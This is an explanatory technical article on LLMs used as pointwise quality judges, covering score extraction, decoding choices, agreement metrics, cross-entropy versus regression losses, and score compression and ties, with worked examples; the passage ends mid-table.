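# Large language models as numerical quality estimators: score compression, calibration and missed errors

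## How a language model is made to give a quality score

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that extends a text piece by piece, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. In recent years, researchers and companies have used LLMs to grade writing. They show the model a text, ask for a number, and use that number as a measure of quality. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. A number given to one text on its own, rather than in comparison with another, is called a pointwise score.

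The best-documented use is in machine translation. In quality estimation, the judge predicts the rating that humans would give a translation, without a reference translation to check it against. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes automatic scoring as critical to both research on translation systems and large commercial translation workflows. A low score can flag a sentence for correction.

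LLM quality scores are used both to rank translation systems and to train them. In 2025 the translation competition run by WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, received more entries than human raters could assess. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025) therefore had two LLM judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, score the entries in 30 language pairs. They combined these scores with those of specially trained metrics and typically sent 18 systems per language pair on to the human raters. For the other systems, the automatic ranking was final. Some competing teams had used the same judge prompt as a reward model, training their own systems to maximise the scores it produced.

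Judges also score summaries, student essays and chatbot answers. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested current judges on answers to 500 difficult chatbot requests, generated writing, maths and code. Comparing two texts would be enough for many of these jobs, but not all. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade students' maths solutions, lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback as uses that need an absolute judgment.

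### The human ratings behind the scores

A judge's score stands in for a human rating. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes three common kinds of rating for translation alone. In direct assessment, raters who are mostly not experts give each translation a number from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark errors, and a formula calculates the score by adding 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, so lower is better. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark the errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. At WMT in 2025, the guidance for this overall score described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

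Other fields mostly use shorter scales. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known collection of summaries as test data. The collection has seven-point ratings for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall helpfulness.

The human score a model is meant to predict is often an average. *When LLMs Struggle* (Sindhujan, Kanojia and colleagues, 2025) explains that a direct assessment score is the mean of at least three raters' scores, because individual raters are subjective. A judge that writes only whole numbers from 1 to 5 cannot match an average of 3.7. Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge should not be expected to match human ratings perfectly. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists annotated the same English–Russian translations, and one expert's annotations agreed with those of the other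 two about 75% of the time on which of two translations was better.

### One request from start to finish

*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) provides the standard example of a scoring prompt. The simplest version opens with "Score the following translation from", names the two languages, and specifies "a continuous scale from 0 to 100". It defines only the ends of the scale, where zero means "no meaning preserved" and one hundred means "perfect meaning and grammar". The source sentence and the translation follow the instruction, and the last line contains only the word "Score:". An optional line supplies a human reference translation; without it, the task is quality estimation.

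Lavie and colleagues illustrate score prediction with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which they score at 25%. Once the prompt contains this pair, the model has to continue the text after "Score:".

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. When asked for a score, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and most of the probability will fall on numbers. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.4 to 20, 0.3 to 30, 0.2 to 10 and 0.1 to 60. The probabilities of the possible scores for one text make up the score distribution.

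A number may be one token or several, depending on the model. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that Qwen models split every number into single digits, while OpenAI's open-weight models and newer Llama models have a separate token for each number of up to three digits. So 87 is two tokens in a Qwen model and one in a newer Llama model. When 87 is two tokens, its probability is the probability of "8", times the probability of "7" after "8", times the probability that no further digit follows.

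When a model writes a score digit by digit, choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely score. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.55 as the first digit and "9" a probability of 0.45. The most likely second digit is "5" in both cases, with a probability of 0.4 after "8" and 0.9 after "9". Ignoring the small chance of a third digit, 85 has a probability of 0.22 and 95 has a probability of about 0.41. The program still writes 85, because it chooses the first digit without taking the second into account.

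The software then picks one number, the printed score, in a way that depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature zero it takes the most likely token each time, and at higher temperatures it draws tokens at random, using probabilities that the temperature has flattened or sharpened. In the invented case above, temperature zero gives a printed score of 20. The expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, would be 8 + 9 + 2 + 6 = 25. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses this average instead of the most likely number. One reason to do so is that, as *TRACT* (2025) explains, ordinary decoding minimises the chance of missing the exact number but ignores the size of the miss. Most users never see the distribution and work with the printed score.

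The model returns its score as text, such as the characters "2" and "0" for 20, and a program must convert it to a number. This is usually trivial, but some older GPT models tended to add an explanation, so Kocmi and Federmann kept only the first number in the reply. When they asked for one to five stars, the replies included "two", "2 stars" and rows of asterisks. If a reply contained no valid score, they raised the temperature step by step and took the first answer inside the range. Sindhujan and colleagues instead dropped such replies from their analysis, which is harmless if there are few. But Llama-2-13B failed to return a score for 461 of 867 segments on one Romanian–English test set, so Cui (2025) left it out of a comparison in *LLMs Are Not Scorers*.

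When a judge reasons in writing before it answers, its score is harder to extract because the reasoning may contain other digits ("Step 2", "5 charts"). *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges of images and text on a five-point scale, describes a typical routine. The program looks for "Score:" and takes the first digit from 1 to 5 after it. If that fails, it looks for a rating digit near the words "score" or "rating", and as a last resort it scans backwards from the end. A manual check of 300 outputs found no extraction errors. The score distribution of a judge that reasons first depends on the reasoning it wrote, so a second run can give a different distribution for the same text.

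Scales vary too, and people who compare them usually convert each score to a 0–100 range by subtracting the lowest possible score, dividing by the width of the scale and multiplying by 100. Kim and colleagues did this for thirteen scales, some ordinary, such as 0 to 5, and some deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48, where a score of 1.11 becomes 50.

### Numbers as text and numbers from a regression head

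Statisticians call this task regression, which means learning to predict a number from an input with small errors. Someone collects texts with human ratings, chooses a measure of error (the loss), and adjusts a model until its average loss on those texts is as low as possible. The most common loss is the squared difference between prediction and rating, under which a miss of 40 points counts 400 times as much as a miss of 2. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) defines the task formally as using pairs of a text *x* and a real number *y* to find a function ŷ(*x*) that keeps the chosen loss small.

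An LLM can do regression without writing anything. As it reads a text, it builds up a list of internal numbers, a vector, for each token. A regression head is a small added layer that turns these vectors directly into one number. In the simplest design it averages them into a single vector *v* and computes

ŷ = *w* · *v* + *b*,

where training on human ratings sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Google's translation metric MetricX-25 works in this way. Juraska and colleagues took Gemma 3, an open-weight LLM with 12 billion parameters, replaced its text output with a regression head, and trained the result on years of WMT ratings. They add a label to the input that indicates whether the output should follow the MQM or the ESA ratings, so one head serves both.

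A regression head outputs a number directly instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary, so it has no temperature to set and no reply to parse, and it can give 71.38 as easily as 70. It must be trained on ratings before it is useful. A prompted judge needs no ratings, which is much of its appeal, and anyone can change its scale or criteria by editing a sentence in the prompt. But it has to generate its score as text, the same way it generates prose.

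### Measuring agreement

Take five texts, each with a human rating and a judge's score. The figures are invented.

| Text | Human rating | Judge's score | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | +60 |
| B | 45 | 85 | +40 |
| C | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| D | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| E | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Mean | 60 | 89 | +29 |

The judge gets the order right, except that it does not distinguish D from E. Its scores are far too high and span 15 points, while the human ratings span 75.

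Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. For each text, the human rating's difference from the human mean is multiplied by the judge's score's difference from the judge's mean, and the products are added up (750 here). This sum is divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(3450 × 170). The result is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relation. Adding 10 to all of the judge's scores, or halving them, would not change the correlation. If the judge gave every text a 95, the correlation would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

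Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks. The humans rank the texts 1 to 5 from worst to best. The judge's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, because D and E tie for fourth and fifth place. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.97.

Kendall correlation compares how the judge and the humans order pairs of texts. Five texts make ten pairs, and the judge orders nine of them as the humans do and ties one, giving both texts the same score. How to count ties has been disputed, and Kocmi and Federmann recount how the rule at WMT changed repeatedly. The 2011 rule counted a tie by the judge as a disagreement, which gives (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. Kocmi and Federmann use Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties by dividing agreements minus disagreements by the square root of the number of pairs the humans separate times the number the judge separates. This gives 9 / √(10 ×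 9) ≈ 0.95. The choice can matter a great deal for a judge that prints round numbers, but it hardly matters for a regression head, which rarely gives two different texts identical scores.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the errors. It is the square root of the average squared difference in the last column, which here is 35.6 points, a very poor result on a scale of 100. Part of the error arises because the judge's scores are 29 points too high on average, and subtracting 29 from every score lowers the RMSE to 20.6. Most of the remaining error arises because the scores are too close together. Stretching them around their mean by a factor of about 4.4, in addition to the subtraction, lowers the RMSE to 5.3.

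A judge can therefore be good in one respect and bad in another. The one in the table has good discrimination, meaning that it gives better texts higher scores. But its calibration is poor, because texts it scores at 80 or 90 do not have human ratings around 80 or 90. It also shows score compression, meaning that its scores vary less across texts than the human ratings they should predict.

All of these measures apply to single texts, which translation researchers call the segment level. At the system level, researchers average each system's scores over a whole test set and count how many pairs of systems fall in the same order as under human rating. Averaging hides many errors in the scores. For example, a judge that scores every system 29 points too high can still pick the better of two. Kocmi and Federmann's prompt did better at the system level than on single segments.

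### The complaints and the proposed explanation

Critics claim that printed scores have three weaknesses. They bunch on a few values, so texts of quite different quality get the same or nearly the same score. Their meaning is unstable, so an 85 from one model, prompt or task may correspond to a 70 from another. And they barely change when an otherwise good text contains a small but serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing "not". A common explanation is the training objective. Language models learn by cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the probability they gave to the correct next token, whereas regression minimises numerical error. Sahoo and colleagues call this an inherent mismatch in objectives, and Cui likewise argues that models trained for next-token prediction are poorly suited to scoring. If this explanation is right, training a judge on squared error should greatly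 reduce all three weaknesses. But a better loss function may not help with any that come instead from the numbers people habitually write, from alignment training (the instruction and preference tuning that follows pre-training), or from the judge's failure to detect the error.

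## What next-token training optimises and what regression requires

The argument against next-token training has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cross-entropy ignores numerical distance. If the right score is 80, a guess of 79 is as wrong as a guess of 10.
2. A model trained on cross-entropy learns which number tends to follow a text of a certain kind, and this differs from learning how good the text is.
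3. The software then picks one number from the score distribution.
4. So the printed score is a poor estimate of the human rating.

Sahoo and colleagues and Cui both start from the mismatch between next-token prediction and regression, without deriving it step by step. Only the claim about distance concerns the loss. Which numbers follow which texts depends on the training data, and the choice of a single number comes after training.

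### The two losses

Let *x* be the prompt, including the text to score, and *y* the human rating. If the model writes *y* as the tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ, its cross-entropy loss is

L(cross-entropy) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −[log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*t*ₘ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ₋₁)].

A regression model that predicts ŷ(*x*) has the squared-error loss

L(squared error) = (*y* − ŷ(*x*))².

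Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct number. Suppose people rated a translation 80. One model gives 80 a probability of 0.3 and 79 a probability of 0.7. Another gives 80 the same probability but puts the remaining 0.7 on 10. Both have a cross-entropy loss of −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Their expected scores are 79.3 and 31, with squared errors of 0.49 and 2,401. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) also describes cross-entropy as rewarding exact matches and treating all wrong number tokens equally.

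Splitting a number into digits does not make the loss reflect numerical distance, because the loss gives every digit the same weight. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a target of 100, for which 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, although 101 is off by 1 and 200 is off by 100. *DEL* (2026), a study of how language models learn digits, lists GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral among the model families that rely on this loss.

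So the premise about distance is true, at least for one training example at a time.

### Which numbers follow which texts

Pre-training data contains numbers after many kinds of text, such as stars after product reviews and marks after essays. *CausalFlip* (2026), a study of causal reasoning in language models, points out that next-token training rewards any statistical regularity that makes the next token easier to predict, including spurious ones. If the writers on a website give nearly everything an 85, then 85 is a good prediction there whatever the quality of the text. Cui suspects that models repeat the same whole numbers when scoring translations because they have memorised patterns. Sahoo and colleagues make the milder point that judges learned from general world knowledge, so their scores have no particular reason to fit the scale of a given domain.

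Next-token training and regression are less different than they may seem. Where the scores writers give depend on quality, a model must pick up on quality to predict them well. The scores also depend on other things, such as a site's habits or a reviewer's generosity, and these distort the model's estimates of quality. Training with a different loss would not remove that distortion. A regression head trained with squared error on the same web pages would learn the average score that follows a given kind of text, so if the writers were too generous, its predictions would be too high.

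### The best single guess

Suppose the model's probability for each score equals the true chance that a human rater would give that score. The model still has to output one number, and the best choice depends on the error metric.

If all that matters is hitting the exact rating, a guess *v* fails with probability 1 − *p*(*v*), which is smallest for the most probable score, the mode. If the cost of a miss is its absolute size, the best guess is the median. Raising the guess slightly brings it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it, so raising it pays as long as more than half of the probability lies above. For squared error, the expected cost splits into two parts,

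E[(*y* − *v*)²] = Var(*y*) + (μ − *v*)²,

where μ is the mean of the distribution. The guess has no influence on the variance, so the best it can do is make the other part zero by equalling the mean, which is the expected score.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* with the product review "This keybord [sic] is suitable for fast typers". They suppose that a model asked for the star rating assigns a probability of 0.3 to 1 star, 0.3 to 3 stars and 0.4 to 5 stars. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 0.3 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.2.

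| Guess | Chance of missing the exact rating | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.6 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 0.7 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 1.0 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mean, 3.2 stars, has the lowest expected squared error, even though no customer can give that rating. The mode's error is more than twice as large. A random draw from the distribution, which is what a judge outputs at a temperature of 1, does little better than the mode, with an expected squared error of twice the variance, or 5.52.

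The mean is also the right choice for one measure of discrimination, in which the penalty for putting two texts in the wrong order equals the gap between their ratings. Lukasik and colleagues cite a result showing that sorting texts by their mean predicted score minimises this penalty. For example, a judge that prints the mode would rank the keyboard review level with a product certain to get 5 stars, while one that uses the mean would rank it lower.

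But the mean does not cure score compression. Across a collection of texts, the variance of the ratings is

Var(*y*) = Var(E[*y* | *x*]) + E[Var(*y* | *x*)].

The first term on the right is the variance of the ideal predictions, and the second is the average uncertainty remaining about each text's rating. Unless the ratings are perfectly predictable, the ideal predictions vary less than the ratings do. A judge that minimised squared error would therefore still compress its scores somewhat, whereas one that printed the most probable rating for each text could compress them less but make larger errors.

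Lukasik and colleagues call their method regression-aware inference, or RAIL. It samples several answers from the model, converts them to numbers and takes the mean or median, depending on the error measure. Alternatively, it obtains the model's probability for each value on a grid, such as 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, and uses those probabilities to compute the expected score.

Their experiments used Google's PaLM-2 models, which are now several generations old. One test set consisted of sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. Averaging 16 sampled answers, instead of taking the most likely token at each step, lowered the RMSE by 3 to 5%, from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. The ranking of the pairs improved more. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the largest model rose from 0.905 to 0.961, probably in part because averaging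 separates pairs that would otherwise get the same printed score. On Amazon reviews, taking the median of sampled answers lowered the largest model's absolute error only from 0.294 to 0.291.

The gains are far smaller than in the keyboard example, where the choice of number more than halves the squared error. One reason is that Lukasik and colleagues gave extra weight to the more probable answers, which pulls the average towards the mode. Another is that real score distributions are often narrower than the one invented for that example. The benefit shrank as the models grew, and in some cases the larger models' distributions were also more concentrated. When nearly all the probability is on one number, the mode, median and mean are almost the same.

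### Two lemmas about cross-entropy training

A year later, a largely overlapping team moved from studying how to read a prediction from the model's distribution to studying how to train that distribution. In *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider a model fine-tuned with cross-entropy on human ratings. They ask how large its errors can be when its distribution *p* is close to the true distribution *P*. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(*P*‖*p*), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This divergence is also the amount by which the model's average cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value, so it is the part of the loss that training can remove.

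Lemma 1 is about the mode. Take a scale that includes 0 and has *N* as its highest score, and choose any ε from 0 to 0.5. Then there are distributions *P* and *p* for which

D(*P*‖*p*) ≤ ε and (E_P[*y*] − mode of *p*)² ≥ (*N*/2)².

Because ε can be 0, the lemma covers a model whose distribution is perfect. If half of all raters score a text 0 and the other half score it 100, the mean is 50. A model that gives each score a probability of exactly 0.5 matches the raters' distribution, but it prints either 0 or 100, which is 50 points from the mean. More training on cross-entropy cannot reduce this error, because the loss is already at its minimum.

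Lemma 2 is about the expected score. Under the same conditions there are distributions for which

D(*P*‖*p*) ≤ ε and (E_P[*y*] − E_p[*y*])² ≥ (*N*/4)² ε.

The proof again puts all the probability on the two ends of the scale. Suppose 55% of raters give a text 0 and 45% give it 100, but the model swaps the two percentages. The divergence is only about 0.02, yet the true mean is 45 and the model's expected score is 55. That is a squared error of 100, well above the 12.5 that the lemma guarantees. If the two ratings had been 50 and 51, the same swap would have produced the same divergence but moved the mean by only 0.1 points. Cross-entropy is the same in both cases, so training penalises the 10-point error no more than the 0.1-point error.

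Both lemmas show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Raters who disagree about a translation are more likely to give it 70 and 80 than 0 and 100, and then the mode is at most 10 points from the mean. The error in Lemma 2 is also limited, because by Pinsker's inequality the squared error of the expected score is at most *N*² × D(*P*‖*p*) / 2. As the model's distribution approaches the true one, the error of the expected score must therefore vanish, although the error of the mode may not.

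Lemma 1 therefore identifies a lasting fault in using the mode as the predicted score, not in the loss. Lemma 2 does concern the loss, but the weakness it describes goes away as the fit improves. As a remedy, Lukasik and colleagues propose training on the squared error of the expected score, which gave lower errors than cross-entropy in their tests.

### Why cross-entropy can still learn the right distribution

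The main objection to the argument starts from a theorem in statistics. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcomes really follow. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Cross-entropy has this property. If ratings follow *P* and the model's distribution is *p*, the average loss is

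Σ *P*(*y*) × (−log *p*(*y*)) = H(*P*) + D(*P*‖*p*),

where H(*P*), the entropy of the true distribution, does not depend on the model. The divergence is zero when *p* equals *P* and positive otherwise, so the true distribution is the only minimum.

Suppose that 60% of raters give a certain kind of translation a 70 and the other 40% give it an 80. A model that assigns these scores probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.673. The loss rises to 0.778 if the model assigns 0.8 and 0.2, and to 0.693 if it assigns 0.5 to each. Training therefore favours probabilities that match the raters' frequencies. The expected score is then 74, which is also the prediction that minimises squared error.

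This considerably weakens the premise about distance. The two models that each gave the correct 80 a probability of 0.3 had the same loss on that one translation. But over many similar translations, people will give ratings like 78, 79 and 82, and almost never 10. A model that keeps assigning a probability of 0.7 to 10 has too little left for the ratings people give, so its average loss will be high. Distance therefore affects the loss through the data, because similar texts tend to get similar ratings.

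The guarantee requires plenty of data, a model flexible enough to represent the true distribution and a training procedure that finds the minimum. With few ratings, cross-entropy is at a disadvantage in principle. A model trained with squared error can learn from one rating of 80 that 79 is a better guess than 10, whereas a model trained with cross-entropy has to learn this from other examples or rely on what it has already learned about numbers. Training also recovers the distribution in the training data, which for a judge fine-tuned on human ratings is the distribution of those ratings. For a prompted judge that has never trained on such ratings, it is the distribution of numbers that follow similar text in the pre-training data, and a strictly proper loss does not guarantee that this matches the distribution of human ratings.

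### Decoding-based regression

*Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) tests how much prediction worsens in practice when the loss does not account for numerical distance. Song and Bahri train a network with ordinary cross-entropy to predict a quantity by writing it digit by digit. They call this network a decoding-based regressor.

Their theory treats the simplest case. Scale the quantity to lie between 0 and 1, and write it in binary. The first digit gives the half of the range that contains the number, the second gives the half of that half, and so on. The digits 0, 1, 1 lead to the interval from 0 to 1/2, then to the interval from 1/4 to 1/2, and finally to the interval from 3/8 to 1/2. After *k* digits the model has divided the range into 2ᵏ bins and has a probability for each. Let *f* be the true probability density, and assume it is smooth. If the model learns from *n* data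 points, the expected squared difference between its density and *f*, added up over the range, is

(2⁻²ᵏ / 12) ∫ *f* ′(*y*)² d*y* + 2ᵏ / *n*,

apart from small terms. The first part is the bias, which arises because wide bins cannot follow a curve, and each extra digit divides it by four. The second part is the variance, which arises because narrow bins contain few data points, and each extra digit doubles it. With 16,384 data points from a bell curve, the best compromise was about five digits, or 32 bins. With more data the model can use more digits, and both parts shrink towards zero.

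The theorem makes the strong assumption that the network can fit any distribution over the 2ᵏ bins and that training finds the best fit. This assumption failed in experiments with only 1,024 data points and more than nine digits, but the failure improved the results. The formula predicts a large error in this case because the bins are nearly empty, and the decoder's error was clearly smaller. Song and Bahri suggest that the network has a bias towards smooth distributions. It seems to spread probability over neighbouring numbers even though the loss doesn't require this.

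They then compared the decoder with a regression head trained on squared error and a histogram head, which gives a probability to each of a fixed set of bins in a single step. All three received the same features from the same kind of network, and the decoder had only one layer and less than 10% of the parameters. On synthetic functions with five inputs, the Kendall correlation between predictions and true values was 0.896 for the better of two decoders and 0.891 for the regression head. With 20 inputs, the regression head's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.868 versus 0.861.

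On two collections of real prediction tasks with up to 10,000 training examples each, the decoder beat the regression head in most tasks, in a few by more than 0.3 in Kendall correlation. It also beat the histogram head in the vast majority. With only about ten training examples, the regression head did worse than the decoder in some tasks because its training was numerically unstable, even though the decoder had to learn what the digits mean. Song and Bahri also tested how well each method predicted the whole distribution on 25 further datasets. The decoders were reliable throughout, while a mixture of bell curves was sometimes the best method and sometimes very poor.

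Later work has mostly confirmed this. In *Regression Language Models for Code*, Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2025) predict quantities such as memory use and running time from a program's text. They call it a "common misconception" that regression with a language model needs a regression head. In their comparison of networks with the same number of layers, a decoder trained on cross-entropy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.800. A regression head trained on squared error reached 0.717 when the targets were first scaled to a common range, and 0.478 without scaling.

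Chen and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they tested several losses on the same 100 tabular tasks. One of these, NTL, supplements cross-entropy with a penalty that grows with distance from the correct digit. If the correct digit is 8, a probability of 0.7 on the digit 7 adds 0.7 × 1 to the loss, and the same probability on the digit 1 adds 0.7 × 7. Chen and colleagues also trained a cross-entropy decoder further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete number and receives a lower reward the larger the number's squared error.

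| Output and training | Average RMSE |
|---|---|
| Regression head, squared error | 0.556 |
| Histogram head | 0.544 |
| Decoder, cross-entropy, median of samples | 0.548 |
| Decoder, cross-entropy, mean of samples | 0.533 |
| Decoder, cross-entropy plus NTL, mean of samples | 0.531 |
| Decoder, reinforcement learning on squared error, mean of samples | 0.515 |

The decoder trained on plain cross-entropy did better than the regression head trained on squared error, which is evidence against the claim that next-token training is unfit for regression. Adding a distance penalty to the loss for each digit made almost no difference, possibly because the penalty is the same for a wrong tens digit as for a wrong units digit. Rewarding the accuracy of the whole number improved results by about 3%, and taking the mean rather than the median of the same samples improved them by nearly as much.

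Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the critics. They took a model that Akhauri's team had already trained and gave it further cross-entropy training to predict how long small graphics-processor programs take to run. The Spearman correlation rose slightly, from 0.536 to 0.555, but the RMSE rose from 1.1 to 16.4. Reinforcement learning on the numerical error left the RMSE at 1.1 and raised the correlation to 0.598. The model wrote its numbers with an exponent, so one wrong token could make a prediction ten or a hundred times too large, and cross-entropy penalises that no more than an error in the last digit. A rating scale that stops at 100 limits the size of such errors, but the experiment shows that a model can keep its discrimination while its numerical errors grow sharply.

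None of these decoders is an LLM judge. Song and Bahri trained small networks from scratch on the quantity they had to predict. In their set-up, every digit has its own token and the program blocks any token that would not form a valid number. They describe this as an ideal that LLMs only approximate. Akhauri and colleagues found that the number format matters, with a correlation of 0.747 for a special digit-by-digit format and at most 0.698 for the ordinary tokens of Google's T5Gemma model. Song and Bahri left open what happens when a model writes other text before the number or goes through reinforcement learning, and many current judges do both.

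### Four possible culprits

A printed score can differ from the human rating because of the training loss, how the program extracts a number from the output distribution, the training data, or alignment training. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

Isolating the effect of the loss requires training the same model on the same ratings, once with cross-entropy and once with a numerical loss, and deriving scores from both distributions in the same way. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is close to this design. If its 3% gain were also typical of text scoring, the loss would be a minor cause of poor scores.

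The readout is the easiest to test because testing it requires no training, only a comparison of the errors from the mode and the mean of the same distribution. The difference can be large when the model splits its probability between distant scores, as with the keyboard review, and is negligible when nearly all the probability is on one score. If that score is wrong, no readout will help.

Another test by Akhauri and colleagues gives evidence on the role of training data. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking to predict the same quantities, with between zero and about 50 solved examples. More examples helped, but it still did worse than their own much smaller model on all four datasets. On one of them, its predictions without examples were negatively correlated with the true values. The small model had also trained with cross-entropy, so its advantage cannot come from a better loss, but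 it had trained on many examples of the quantity it was predicting. The test does not isolate the effect of the data, however, because GPT-5-Thinking had been through alignment training and the small model had not. Sahoo and colleagues criticise next-token training, but they also use cross-entropy in one of their own corrective models, which learns from human scores in the domain to predict the most probable rating.

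Alignment training could also harm calibration, because the guarantee for strictly proper losses no longer applies once a developer trains on a different objective. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory in which cross-entropy training should yield answer probabilities that match how often the answers are right, but reinforcement learning can break this match, as can writing out reasoning before the answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which recorded worse calibration after instruction tuning.

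Reinforcement learning can also bring back the problem of distance in a worse form. *REAL* (2026), a study of how to train LLM judges, notes that the usual rewards are binary, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If only the exact rating is rewarded, the best policy for the keyboard review is to answer 5 every time, since 5 is the most likely rating. The distribution then collapses onto 5, so its mean is also 5. A model trained only on cross-entropy would have kept probabilities of 0.3 each on 1 and 3 stars, and a program could still compute the mean of 3.2.

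## Score compression: too little spread and too many ties

Critics use the word "compression" for three patterns. Scores may crowd near the top of the scale, so that weak texts score nearly as high as strong ones. They may sit too close to the middle, with the worst texts scoring too high and the best too low. Or many texts may get exactly the same score. These patterns can occur separately. For example, a regression head that outputs 71.38 for one text and 71.41 for the next has almost no spread but no ties. If a judge gives half of its texts 0 and the other half 100, the spread is wide, but about half of all pairs are tied.

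Each pattern needs its own measure. Researchers measure crowding at the top by comparing the judge's average score, or the share of its scores in the top levels, with the same figure for human raters. This comparison is needed because a high average may simply reflect good texts.

To detect whether a judge's scores are pulled toward the middle, researchers group texts by human rating, average the judge's scores in each group and fit a line. The slope is how many points the judge's score rises for each point of human rating. The invented judge introduced with the agreement measures gave scores from 80 to 95, while the human ratings ran from 20 to 95. Its slope is 750 / 3450, or about 0.22. A related measure divides the standard deviation of the judge's scores by that of the human ratings.

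The natural measure of ties is the share of text pairs that get the same score. The number of different values a judge uses is a poor substitute, since the judge may use most of them rarely. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a reporting standard for LLM judges that includes the ratio of standard deviations, the full distribution of scores, the share of comparisons that the judge decides, and the reliability of the human ratings, which matters a great deal for the slope.

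### Generous scores and undecided pairs

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 chatbot prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Three of the judges were trained specially for judging. Every judge rated each answer separately, ten times on a scale of 1 to 5 and ten times on a scale of 1 to 10, at a temperature of 0.7.

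On the ten-point scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, and the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Two of the stronger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges give high scores because most answers look strong when there is nothing to compare them with. That may be right, but a rejected answer can also be good, since rejection only means that the other answer was better. The small difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence of compression than the high averages.

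They also counted how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's preference between the two answers. The strict count requires the preferred answer to score higher, while the tie-tolerant count also accepts an equal score. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4 in 50.1% of cases under the strict count and 92.6% under the tolerant one, so it gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of cases. The same subtraction gives the other judges' tie rates and shows how a longer scale changes them.

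| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Rejected answer higher | Agreement when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 84% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 52% |

When the scale had twice as many levels, Llama tied far less often, and most of the newly decided pairs agreed with GPT-4. InternLM's ties also fell by half, but its newly decided pairs split almost evenly between agreement and disagreement. Its ties had hidden that it could hardly tell the answers apart. A high tie rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the scale is too coarse to record distinctions the judge can make or the judge can't make them.

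Girrbach and colleagues break ties at random in their later comparisons, which inflates the accuracy of a judge that ties often. In their example, a judge orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% incorrectly, and ties the other half. Random tie-breaking gets about half of those ties right, which raises the judge's accuracy from 40% to 65%.

### Ties from printing the likeliest score

Some ties arise after the model has computed its probabilities. Suppose a judge has the following score distributions for two texts, and the program prints the most likely score for each.

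| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.0 |
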